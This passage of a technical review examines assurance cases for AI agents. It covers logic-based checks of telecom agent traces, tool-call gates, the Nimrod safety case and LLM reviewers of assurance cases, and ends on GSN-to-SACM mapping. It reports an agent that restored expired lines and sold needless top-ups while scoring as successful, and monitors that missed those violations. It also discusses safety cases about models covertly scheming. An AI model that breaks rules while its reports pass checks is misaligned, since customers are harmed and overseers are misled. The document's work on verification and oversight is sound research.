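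In words, the agent never restores a line after a record has shown that the line's contract has ended. Huang writes a separate version for the contract's true state, and the two versions agree only if the billing record is up to date and available.

### Whether the reasons still stand

An agent can follow every rule about events and still act for no good reason. In run 418e4cc9, a customer cannot get online. The agent finds that the customer has used 8.7 of 15 GB and tells them that the data limit is not the problem. After trying several other repairs, it checks again, gets the same result and says there is plenty of data left. At step 48 it still sells the customer another gigabyte for $2.00.

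The policy requires the agent to check usage before a top-up, obtain the price, and sell at most 2 GB. The agent did all three, but it was wrong to sell the top-up. The only reason for a top-up is an empty allowance, and the agent had twice read that the allowance was not empty.

Huang adds a second layer to the logic for such cases. At each step, a program called an interpreter reads the agent's context and builds a small argument from it, containing premises, such as "usage is 8.7 of 15 GB", and proposed actions, such as "sell a top-up". One kind of link records that an item depends on another, and a second kind records that two items contradict each other. When new information undermines a premise, that premise and everything that depends on it are no longer accepted.

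An action is "grounded" if the structure contains an argument for it, and that argument and everything beneath it still stand. Huang can then write the failure in run 418e4cc9 as:

$$\mathbf{F}\,\exists a\,\bigl(\mathrm{Exec}(a) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{grounded}(a)\bigr)$$

The formula means that at some step the agent executes an action that is not grounded. The temporal part (**F**, "at some step") comes from the layer about events, and "grounded" comes from the layer about reasons. The formula also covers an agent that acts on a fact after seeing it corrected.

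This structure resembles a small assurance case for a single action, with the contradictions acting as defeaters. Checking it is quick and needs no language model. The uncertain part is the interpreter, which has to turn a conversation into premises and links. The result represents only what the text in front of the agent supports, and Huang does not claim that it matches what the model "believes". If the interpreter misses a premise, the check misses whatever depended on it.

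### What the assessor, the agent and the gate can decide

Huang distinguishes three viewpoints by the information available at each.

| Viewpoint | Information | Can decide | Cannot decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The complete log, sometimes with notes about the test | Whether a diagnostic followed every repair | Whether a contract had really ended, if the record was wrong |
| Agent | The text so far and the action it proposes | Whether its reasons for the action still stand | Whether it will run a diagnostic later |
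| Gate | The same as the agent, but it can only refuse tool calls | Whether to block a restoration after a record has shown an ended contract | Whether a closing message to the customer has support |

As written above, φ₇ suits only the assessor, because it makes a promise about all later steps and nobody can check those while the run continues. Huang rewrites it to look backwards, using **O** for "at this step or some earlier one":

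$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall \ell\,\bigl(\mathrm{Exec}(\mathrm{resume}(\ell)) \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{O}\,\mathrm{ended}(\ell)\bigr)$$

This means that whenever the agent restores a line, no record so far shows that the line's contract has ended. On a completed run, the two formulas always give the same answer, since both forbid restoring a line after a record that its contract has ended. But a gate can test the backward-looking version at the moment of the call, as long as it still has the earlier record.

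The rule "run a diagnostic after every repair" cannot be rewritten this way, because a gate can only prevent actions. A duty to act needs either an assessor or ordinary software that performs the action itself.

The difference between the assessor's viewpoint and the agent's also affects who deserves blame. Four of the twenty rules in Huang's test apply only when a particular fault is present, and the assessor knows the fault from the benchmark's notes, which the agent never saw. These four rules account for 307 of the 540 violations Huang counts, excluding those of a formatting rule. An assessor can correctly report that the agent skipped a relevant check, even though the agent could not have known the check was relevant.

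### The ledger

Huang collects the results in a ledger. Each entry is an obligation, made up of a deployment, a formula, a condition for when the formula applies, and a standard of proof. There are three standards:

- An exact claim has to hold on every possible run of the deployment, under stated assumptions.
- A suite claim needs a minimum number of test runs in which the rule applied, and no violations among them.
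- A risk claim has to keep the probability of a violation below a stated limit, at a stated level of confidence.

The ledger then gives each obligation one of three statuses. It is *established* if the evidence meets the standard for that deployment. It is *addressed but not established* if some available method could test it but the evidence falls short, for example because a run broke the rule. It is *unaddressed* if no available method could settle it. Some of the entries for the telecom agent are:

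| Obligation | Deployment | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a line's record before restoring it | As tested | Suite | Established: no violations in the 83 runs where it applied |
| Do not restore a line after a record has shown an ended contract | As tested | Suite | Addressed but not established: 30 violations |
| The same | With a gate | Exact | Established, if every such call goes through the gate and the gate has the earlier records |
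| Never restore a line whose contract has really ended | Either | Exact | Unaddressed: no method reads the contract's true state |
| Keep the chance of breaking any rule below a limit | Either | Risk | Unaddressed: no method supplies such a bound |

The first two rows match claims G2 and G3 in the company's argument. The agent always read the record and then usually ignored its contents, so better look-ups would not have helped. The fourth row is G1, which no number of traces can settle without something like A1.

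Huang's ledger does not allow evidence from one deployment to be used for another without a separate argument. A person filling in a GSN diagram could easily combine the gate's guarantee with test results from before the gate existed and conclude that the agent follows the whole policy. The ledger rejects that combination automatically.

A company could keep the ledger inside a SACM file. An unaddressed obligation would become a claim that needs support, and one with a counterexample would become a defeated claim. SACM has these labels but no procedure for assigning them, which the ledger would provide. However, the ledger's procedure is only as good as the list of obligations, and the suite standard in Huang's test requires only one applicable run without a violation.

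### The test on 456 runs

Huang's 456 telecom runs consist of four trials of each of 114 tasks, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The agent ran on an early-2025 model, so the figures illustrate the method rather than how current agents behave.

The checking tools were also stand-ins for the actual methods. The rule checker used twenty rules that Huang extracted from the company's policy and workflow and that people then audited. The support check replaced the interpreter with two fixed tests. The agent had to see a healthy diagnostic before saying that it had fixed a fault, and an empty allowance before selling a top-up. The monitor was a simple statistical classifier that raised an alarm if the run so far resembled runs that the benchmark had marked as failures.

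| Check, in the order added | Runs it flags | Total flagged so far | Runs that only this check flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 391 | 95 |
| Support check | 117 | 401 | 5 |
| Monitor | 183 | 407 | 6 |

The rule checker contributes the most evidence. Its figures leave out the formatting rule, which the agent broke in 452 runs by combining text with a tool call. A second program, written independently to check the same rules, gave the same verdict for every rule on every run. This makes coding errors unlikely, but any misreading of the policy would affect both programs.

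The support check adds only ten runs to the total, but 71 of the 117 runs it flags had passed the benchmark. In nearly all of the 117, the agent told the customer it had fixed the fault, but no healthy diagnostic supported the claim. These results are weak evidence about the second layer of the logic in general, because the test did not include an interpreter, which is the hardest part of that layer.

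The last six runs the monitor flagged are false alarms by the monitor's own standard, because its purpose was to predict benchmark failures and the benchmark had passed all six. The total of 407 counts runs that at least one tool flagged, so it may differ from the number of bad runs.

The expired-line rule gives the clearest result for the company's argument. The agent broke it in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes. That is a violation rate of 94%, but measured across all 456 runs it would be less than 7%, which could look like an occasional slip. Any report of a violation rate should therefore include how often the rule applied.

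The monitor trained on outcomes caught none of the 30 violations. It had learned to recognise runs that the benchmark marks as failures, and the benchmark does not check for forbidden restorations. When Huang trained the monitor on violations of the expired-line rule, it caught 22 of the 30, but 42 of its 64 alarms were false. On a second set of recordings, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the outcome-trained monitor again caught none of the 22 violations, while one trained on the expired-line rule caught 20.

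The monitor and the benchmark both flagged 161 runs, compared with about 93 expected by chance. Huang counts them as one source of evidence because the monitor learned from the benchmark's verdicts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### What the gate establishes

The tools in the table find violations but do not prevent them. Huang therefore applied a gate's test to every recorded restoration that broke the expired-line rule, at the point in the run where it occurred. The gate rejected all 30 calls.

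The claim that follows is exact because a gate that every call to `resume_line` must pass through covers every conversation. The gate also needs the earlier records.

The claim applies only to the deployment with the gate, though, and the 456 runs came from one without it. Huang replayed recorded calls and did not let the agent continue after a refusal. In run b183c7f2, everything after step 28 happened because the restoration succeeded. If a gate had refused the restoration, the agent might have apologised and handed the customer to a colleague, or it might have told the customer that the line was working. Nobody has recorded such runs, so the ledger has no evidence on the other nineteen rules for the gated deployment.

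This leaves a gap in the company's argument. The gate enforces G3, but an agent that never looks up a line's record can restore an expired line without breaking G3, because no record has shown that the contract ended. G2 is supposed to rule this out, but the evidence for G2 comes from the deployment without the gate. The gate could also enforce G2 by refusing to restore any line that the agent has not first looked up. G1 would then depend on A1 and on the gate working properly, and no longer on the agent's behaviour.

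The gate can also give a reason for each refusal. Huang shows how to enter a rule into the second layer as an argument that contradicts any action the rule forbids. The action then counts as not grounded, and the gate can report which rule was responsible. If a reviewer later decides that the rule is wrong, withdrawing it also withdraws the refusals that depended on it.

### Why a low failure rate does not limit rule violations

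Suppose the company switches to a newer model that completes nearly every task. Huang shows why the new agent could still break many rules.

Call the event that a run fails the benchmark *F*, and the event that it breaks a rule *V*. Every run that breaks a rule either fails the benchmark as well or passes it. Call the runs that break a rule and pass *B*. Then:

$$\Pr(V) \le \Pr(F) + \Pr(B)$$

Testing outcomes bounds Pr(*F*) but not Pr(*B*), because every run in *B* passes the outcome test. An agent could complete every task and break a rule each time, in which case Pr(*F*) is 0 and Pr(*V*) is 1.

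In the telecom runs, the agent broke at least one rule in 338 runs, and 160 of those passed the benchmark. Neither more outcome tests nor a better predictor of outcomes would reveal these violations, so the company has to run the rule checker on successful runs too. This takes little effort with full traces, which is probably the strongest practical reason to keep them.

### How many runs count as independent

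One of the twenty rules allows the agent at most one tool call per message. This rule applied in all 456 runs, and the agent never broke it. The true violation rate could still be above zero, so Huang calculates how high it could plausibly be.

If the agent breaks the rule in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

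$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With *n* = 456, the limit is about 0.66%. But the 456 runs are four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. If all four were identical, the last three would add no information. Huang therefore counts each task once (*n* = 114), which raises the limit to 2.6%. The higher limit is safer to use in an assurance case.

Both figures hold only if future calls resemble the benchmark's tasks, and the benchmark does not show how often real customers have each problem. A company that wants a limit for its own service has to take its test cases from its own traffic.

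### What traces leave out

None of the tools flagged the remaining 49 runs. The agent may still have behaved badly in them, because each tool detects only the faults it was built to find. The framework has a similar limit, since it cannot establish a requirement that nobody has written down. Huang gives the example of an agent that receives only true facts, selected to mislead it. Every rule holds, and the agent's reasons appear sound. Catching this would take a requirement about where the facts came from and what the source left out.

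Other requirements are easy to write but need more detailed records to check. For example, checking that a customer's address goes only to the delivery company requires tracing the address through several steps, and ordinary logs do not record that path. Provenance records like those of PROV-AGENT could supply some of the missing information.

Some claims are about more than one trace. The phone company might want to promise that its agent treats customers alike whatever their names, or that it gives the same answer when a customer asks twice. No single conversation can confirm or refute either promise, because a violation is a difference between two runs. Huang's logic needs an extension to express such claims. The company can still test them with recorded runs, but it has to plan the runs in pairs, changing only the customer's name, for example, and compare the results.

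## Arguments written for readers, human and machine

The people best placed to find a flaw in an assurance case often cannot read formulas. Assumption A1 in the telecom case, for example, is that the record shows every contract that has ended. The company's billing staff would know if the record ran an hour late, but few of them would find A1 in an XMI file or see where a temporal formula relies on it. People who want arguments written for readers hold that an assurance case exists so that others can understand and challenge it, and that each layer of encoding reduces the number who can.

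Readers can also notice a mistake in plain prose that they would miss in an encoded link. Written out, the company's original support for G3 was "The agent got full marks on the benchmark, so it does not restore a line after reading that its contract has ended." A careful reader would ask whether the benchmark checks restorations, a question that the link from G3 to Sn2 in the typed file does not prompt. On this view, a company should put most of its effort into clear sentences and simple diagrams, and encode only what a program will use.

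### A safety case that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In an extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", full of errors, and wrote that it missed the key dangers.

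Haddon-Cave criticised a wider military culture of "paper safety", in which people produce safety documents without making anything safer. According to *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, a summary by the consultancy Risktec, he proposed replacing this with a "risk case" that would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Most of these qualities concern the reader. Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But the ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases themselves, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

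Supporters of encoding conclude instead that documents turn into paperwork when nothing connects them to the engineering. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes three linked tools. The builder imports risk assessments and updates the case after each round of tests, the validator lets a regulator check it, and the registry stores the approved versions. The team, mostly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argues that AI systems need this more than aircraft do. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and a supplier may change the model without telling the companies that use it.

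Such tools would help with stale or missing evidence. They would help much less with missed hazards, because a program cannot trace a hazard that nobody has entered, and a cynical team can fill in every field. Haddon-Cave criticised the content of the case and the attitude of the people who produced it. His criticisms apply to heavy encoding only where it makes the case bulkier or discourages people from reading it.

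### Whether formal arguments repay their cost

Patrick Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, asked in 2015 whether anyone had shown that formalising an assurance argument improves it. Graydon, who had recently moved from a Swedish university to NASA, separates three things that people mean by "formal":

- The notation has fixed rules about which elements can connect, as GSN does.
- The claims use symbols. "The thrust reversers are inhibited when the aircraft is not on the ground" becomes ¬on_grnd ⇒ ¬threv_en.
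- The argument is deductive, so true premises guarantee the conclusion.

These can occur separately, since an argument in ordinary English can be deductive. Fixed rules for a diagram make an argument almost no harder to read, but symbols make it inaccessible to most of the people Graydon lists as users of a safety case, such as managers changing how a system operates.

Making an argument deductive may only move the doubt to its premises. In Graydon's example, the premises are that engineers did an adequate job of identifying hazards and that they manage all the identified hazards acceptably. The conclusion is that they manage all hazards acceptably. An accident from an unidentified hazard would refute the conclusion even if both premises were true. If the first premise becomes "engineers have identified all hazards", the conclusion follows with certainty, but nobody can establish that premise.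 The doubt in the telecom argument is likewise in A1.

Graydon searched four digital libraries for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument", chose 72 papers from their titles and abstracts, and selected 20 after reading the full texts. Few made explicit claims about the benefits of formalisation, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. One team generated GSN diagrams automatically from proofs but found the results unsatisfactory because proofs contain too much detail. Another added annotations so that engineers could, for example, list only the hazards that are both remote and catastrophic, but did not show that such queries improved on text search enough to justify the work of annotating. Brunel and Cazin, who wrote claims in temporal logic, remarked that the aim is to convince a certification authority, not a specialist in temporal logic.

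Graydon alone selected the survey's papers, and looked at only the first 60 results when a search returned a great many. The survey also predates most of the tools in this field. SACM now lets an author keep a sentence beside its formula, so a formal version need not replace the readable one. Yan and colleagues have measured part of the burden of formalisation. Support for its benefit still comes mostly from argument, since neither the York team nor OntoGSN's designers ran the kind of trial with engineers that Graydon asked for.

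### What frontier AI safety cases leave out

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have recently adopted safety cases. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York compared the resulting literature with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They conclude that it uses the name and the diagrams without most of the work that normally goes with them.

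Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of AI safety cases, which tend to be written when a model is ready for release and to rest on tests that found nothing dangerous. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of a crash in testing is only a small part of the case for its safety. A case for an AI model should therefore cover the choice of training data and methods, the controls at release, and monitoring until retirement.

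Feakins and colleagues also find the treatment of hazards inconsistent. They note that some papers count as hazards only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it causes that much harm, and who decides. In established practice, engineers keep a log of hazards, try to remove each one or reduce its risk, and name someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

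A third complaint concerns the argument itself. In one published case, the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. The step from a set of test results to "no risk" is too large, but it is not quite the notation error that the critics suggest, because CAE's building blocks include a step that supports a claim directly with evidence.

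Feakins and colleagues use notation in their own example, a GSN argument that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers two hazardous events: a model deceiving its developers, and a model helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, it has branches for development, deployment and the period after deployment. The example is an illustration, and they have not tested whether developers who follow it build safer systems.

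Encoding could help with some of this, because a template can make the three branches compulsory and software can report an empty branch or a broad claim without a strategy. Lee and colleagues offer a library of such templates for AI. But a developer could still fill the development branch with a sentence or two written after the work was done, which only a reader would notice.

The phone company's argument relies on tests of a finished agent, which is the weakness that Feakins and colleagues describe. If the argument covered development, the company would also have to explain why it let the agent call `resume_line` without a check.

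### Language models as readers

A newer version of this view relies on language models. Since they can read prose, a company might write its case for people and use a model to do what formal encoding was meant to make possible. A model could detect that a score for hand-overs has little to do with restorations, whereas OntoGSN, for example, does not check the text of a claim.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of assurance cases. The models reviewed four GSN cases, including one for a hospital infusion pump and one for part of Baidu's self-driving software. Each review applied one of four criteria from the GSN standard. The team used three types of prompt: a plain request, a request with step-by-step instructions, and the same instructions with a worked example. They ran every combination five times,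 producing 960 reviews.

No agreed list of the faults in these cases exists, so Yu and colleagues could not measure how often the models were right or how well they agreed with human reviewers. Instead, one member of the team scored every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, following guidelines worked out with a colleague. On a scale from 1 (best) to 5, the averages ranged from 2.92 to 3.59 for plain requests and from 1.95 to 2.58 with step-by-step instructions. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second. The usefulness scores for reviews with a worked example show where the models helped most:

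| What the model had to check | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim connects to its evidence | 2.80 | 3.05 | 3.15 | 3.50 |
| The structure follows the rules | 1.90 | 2.35 | 2.55 | 3.50 |
| The wording is complete and clear | 3.00 | 3.75 | 3.45 | 3.90 |
| The premises are convincing enough | 3.00 | 3.15 | 3.35 | 3.55 |

The models also graded the cases themselves. Their average grades all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, where 1 is perfect, but they rarely agreed on a particular case. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for full agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

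Three studies from 2026, described below, used GPT-4, GPT-4o and two fairly small Qwen models to write cases, raise doubts or judge results. None of the four studies tried a model released in 2026. Current models are far more capable, so a company would probably see fewer errors today than these studies found. Some of the problems, such as reviewing a case without its supporting documents, have less to do with the model.

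### Checking form

A form check tests whether each label is unique, each link is legal and each goal has something beneath it. In the infusion-pump case, five labels, including G3, appear twice. GPT-4.1 found all five in one review. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both elements called G3 lacked support, although one had it. The models generally found at least half of the duplicates but often missed some, and they sometimes referred to elements that were not in the case.

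Ordinary software can find every duplicate in a typed file by comparing the labels, and it gives the same answer each time. For this task, the supporters of encoding are clearly right, and a language model is a poor substitute for a validator. Even Yu and colleagues converted the diagrams into structured text rather than free prose, keeping the labels and links, because the models could process that format more effectively.

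Models might still save work by producing the typed file. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) used data from two earlier studies to compare cases written by GPT-4o with human-written cases for the same systems. It paired each human element with the most similar GPT-4o element, then checked whether the links between the paired elements matched.

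| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Human cases / model's cases | 2 / 32 | 5 / 185 |
| Average elements per case, human / model | 11.5 / 16.2 | 24.2 / 17.1 |
| Share of human elements that found a partner | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Match between links (1 is perfect) | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the model captures content more reliably than structure. The low scores for links support the claim about structure, but the original data had no links for the model's cases, and the researchers asked GPT-4o to add them afterwards.

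The first half is doubtful because the pairing rule, as defined, does not require a minimum similarity, so an element written by a human can be paired with one that means something quite different. The share of paired elements may then mostly reflect how much the model wrote. It is nearly 1 where the model wrote more elements than the humans did, and about three quarters where it wrote fewer. The average similarity of the texts was only 0.04 and 0.11. An engineer who asks a model to turn a report into GSN should probably check the links first, but should check the boxes too.

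### Finding gaps

Some gaps are visible in the structure. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the goal "'Overinfusion' is mitigated" had no evidence and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. A query for goals without a solution would find the same gap more reliably, since all four models missed some goals that had nothing beneath them. The models also reported gaps that did not exist, because the cases referred to outside documents that they had not been given.

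In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) gave a model the documents for an example product, a wildfire monitor with sensors and a camera. Its small manufacturer has to show that the monitor complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. An AI agent running on Qwen3-Coder searched the company's files and wrote 70 cases in the CAE structure for seven of the law's requirements. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 307 cite a document.

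Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues treat the other 49 as a sign of missing documentation, which the company could fix before an audit. That is a practical use, though the agent may sometimes have failed to find the right file. The 86% figure measures only whether a citation exists, so the benchmark score in the telecom case would count as a success because it cites a real file.

Other gaps are doubts that nobody has raised. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) studied 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for an earlier project. The defeaters concern a car's adaptive cruise control and the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory. One is that the collider's case relies on a single system to detect when the particle beam goes astray, and assumes that its warnings always come in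 time. This seems useful to raise. But Rohlinger and colleagues cite Graydon's later observation that researchers in this area often use "defeater" for a hazard or a failure, as here, and not for a flaw in the reasoning. A search for such defeaters may therefore not replace a safety analysis.

Two people had rated each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the problem was, where it lay and why it mattered. They agreed poorly, and Cohen's kappa, the equivalent measure for two raters, never exceeded 0.44. Their ratings of why a doubt about the cruise control mattered matched 42 times out of 75, about as often as expected by chance.

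Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program mainly on the defeaters where the raters agreed and tested it on the rest. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, but this score appears to count an answer as correct if it matches either rater. For the "what" and "why" parts, the program gave the top rating 169 times out of 184. Measured against one rater at a time, the program scored between 0.43 and 0.69. The study is better evidence that experts disagree about which defeaters are good than that software can decide, and that is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on human or machine readers.

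A gap can also lie above the claims, where a requirement should be. AI developers describe their models in model cards and, increasingly, in system cards, which also cover the product around the model. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, start from the observation that these cards rarely link their claims to explicit requirements. They then recovered the missing links for one card by hand, since they considered language models too prone to invention:

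1. Two annotators marked every statement about an ability the system has or lacks, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. With a third expert, they settled on 74 claims after about ten hours of meetings.
2. They worked backwards from each claim to the requirement it seemed to address. The third expert helped them merge and reword the results into 22 requirements.
3. They defined ambiguous words, from the card where possible and from other sources where not.
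4. For two of the requirements, they drew diagrams connecting the conclusion to strategies and evidence.

The links show that the card's evidence is spread unevenly across requirements. Twenty-nine claims bear on a single requirement about chemical and biological capabilities, while "GPT-5 shall be fair" has one claim and one benchmark. The diagram for the chemical and biological requirement also separates the two subjects, which the card discusses together. Several lines of evidence support the biological part, but the chemical part depends on one assessment against a threshold and on the safeguards working.

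Recovered requirements are guesses about what a company intended. One of the 22 reads "GPT-5 shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a possible danger, so this seems close to the opposite of what it wanted. Khuu and colleagues suggest checking the requirements by interviewing the people who wrote the card. A developer could avoid the guessing by publishing numbered requirements and citing them beside each claim. This would take little encoding and would also make the card easier for people to read.

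### Judging whether the evidence is enough

Whether evidence is sufficient depends on facts that may not appear in the case. In an example Yu and colleagues give from the Baidu review, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that one set of operational test logs supported two goals, one about design and one about operation, and that the argument fails if the logs do not cover both. This was the right issue to raise, but the model could not resolve it without the logs.

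Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to determine whether one statement supports another. They used pairs from the generated cases as examples of support, and statements matched with unrelated claims as counterexamples. The model was right on 21 of 24 pairs (88%) from an independent auditor's records.

This training teaches a program to recognise whether evidence is relevant, which is easier than judging whether it is sufficient. "Benchmark scores of the test runs" is relevant to a claim about how the agent behaves, and the program might well accept it as support for G3. The manufacturer's product owner, who also co-wrote the paper, examined a sample of the verdicts and agreed with only 42% of those from the version that scored 88%. With samples this small, neither figure is a reliable guide to how the program would perform on another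 product.

For comparison, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a human review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months, or roughly four person-months in total.

They found some faults of form, such as undefined terms. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or made clear whether "internal deployment" meant one team or all of Google. A controlled vocabulary like SACM's could have exposed these omissions.

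The most important objection was to the premise in DeepMind's argument that a misaligned AI would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that had needed no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike crash exceeds the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion or at least 100 deaths, but the Knight Capital loss falls short of it.

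The reviewers also checked the evidence for the premise. DeepMind had cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing the AI to human employees. Two reviewers tried to weigh the evidence more formally, and reported that the exercise clarified their thinking but that its outputs were of little direct use.

A current language model might well have suggested the CrowdStrike example, and it could have opened the cited section and reported how short it was. Someone would still have to decide whether an accident is a fair comparison for deliberate sabotage. The telecom case calls for less judgement. A reader with the policy, the scoring program and the trace of run b183c7f2 could establish that the score does not support G3, and a recent model with the same three files probably could too. None of these studies gave a model the evidence itself and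 asked whether it was enough.

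## Whether tools can exchange cases without losing meaning

The phone company and its assessor may well use different editors. When the company sends its case as a file, the assessor has to see the same claims, support and doubts, or they will review a different argument. A shared format does not guarantee this, although SACM's supporters expect it to. It only specifies where a program finds each item, and two programs can find the same item but treat it differently.

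### What the tools support

*Two Decades of Assurance Case Tools* (Maksimov, Fung and colleagues, 2018) identified 46 tools and graded the 37 for which there was enough information. Of these, 32 supported GSN. The survey graded six functions, such as creating, maintaining and assessing a case, but not the exchange of cases between tools. The closest function was integration with other assurance work, for which no tool earned the top grade and 38% had no support. The grades were based on documentation and publications, without trying the tools.

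The Safety-Critical Systems Club keeps a shorter list, SCSC's *Tools*, last updated in May 2025. The club does not vouch for any tool's conformance to the GSN standard, and the list's eight entries show how much the meaning of "supports GSN" can vary.

| Tool | Support for GSN, according to the list |
|---|---|
| AdvoCATE (NASA) | Core notation, modules and patterns |
| ASCE (Adelard) | Claims full support for version 3, with modules in a paid plug-in |
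| Astah System Safety | Unclear which version |
| D-Case Editor | Apparently the notation in Tim Kelly's doctoral thesis; no sign of an update since 2011 |
| gsn2x | Core of version 3 and some of modules; no plans yet for patterns, confidence arguments or recorded doubts |
| NOR-STA | Its own metamodel, mapped to GSN; core, with some of modules and patterns |
| SafeTbox | GSN with several extensions, including modules |
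| Socrates | Core notation, with its own symbols for doubts |

Most of these tools could probably exchange a plain diagram of goals and solutions without losing meaning, but gsn2x has no way to represent a defeater drawn in SafeTbox. None of the eight entries mentions SACM, although Adelard has claimed that ASCE supports it.

Older tools each had a private GSN metamodel, and their SACM exports were built for version 1 of SACM. For example, one editor might store a strategy as a box between goals and another as a label on the link, so neither could read the other's file without a converter. The SACM exports would not help, because an importer for version 2 would look for kinds of element that they lacked. In *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, the York team also expected exports to differ because nobody had explained SACM well enough for developers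 to interpret it the same way.

Some of OMG's own files were faulty too. According to OMG's *SACM 2.3 RTF*, the list of issues that led to version 2.3, version 2.2's machine-readable metamodel lacked a tag and used an old version of XMI, and its UML profile had the wrong form. OMG regenerated both files with different software.

### From GSN to SACM, element by element

The official mapping, SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM*, consists of a written description and a conversion program.

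| GSN | SACM | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claim | "Undeveloped" becomes the status "needsSupport" |
| Assumption | Claim with the status "assumed" | Nothing important |
| Justification | Claim with the status "axiomatic" | Nothing important |
| Context | Axiomatic claim or artifact reference | The converter has to know which one the author meant |
| Solution | Artifact reference | The description of the evidence goes in a separate package |
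| Strategy | Argument reasoning | A box between goals becomes a note on a link |
| "Supported by" | Inference or evidence link | The direction reverses |
| "In context of" | Context link | The direction reverses |
| Module | Argument package | Nothing important |
| Away goal (stands for a goal in another module) | Claim that cites another claim | Nothing important |
| Contract module | Package binding | SACM joins packages through their interfaces |

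Support links run in opposite directions in GSN and SACM. When Sn2 supports G3, the link starts at G3 in GSN, but in SACM Sn2 is the source and G3 is the target. The reversal is harmless as long as every developer remembers it.

Context is harder because GSN uses the same symbol for claims and references. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021) gives "The contractors for this project are BTR construction" as an example of a claim and "System design description (Ref Y)" as an example of a reference. C1 in the telecom case contains only "The tested deployment". If the author has flagged it as referring to outside material, such as the deployment manifest, it becomes an artifact reference. Otherwise it becomes a claim, even though the phrase cannot be true or false.

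SCSC's description and program also differ on such claims. The description makes them axiomatic, but the program sets no status, so they get SACM's default, "asserted". This makes it look as if the author must support what is only background information.

Templates lose more. The company's template "The agent complies with rule R" is both uninstantiated, because R is still blank, and undeveloped, because it has no support yet. The program handles either condition alone but has no branch for a goal with both, so it gives such a goal the default values and outputs it as a finished, asserted claim. It also drops GSN's marks for links that are optional or that repeat, for example once for every rule. It has no conversion rule for GSN's choice symbol, which offers alternatives within a template.

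OMG has drafted a mapping of its own for SACM 2.4. In OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*, it maintains that SACM can capture every GSN concept but concedes that the two have no one-to-one correspondence. Its mapping differs from SCSC's on several parts of the telecom argument:

| Part of the telecom case | SCSC's mapping | OMG's draft |
|---|---|---|
| S1, the reasoning step | A note on one inference, from G2 and G3 together to G1 | An end point of three inferences: G2 to S1, G3 to S1 and S1 to G1 |
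| The link from A1 to S1 | Context | Inference |
| C1, the tested deployment | Claim or artifact reference | Artifact |
| Sn2, the benchmark scores | Reference to an artifact | Artifact |

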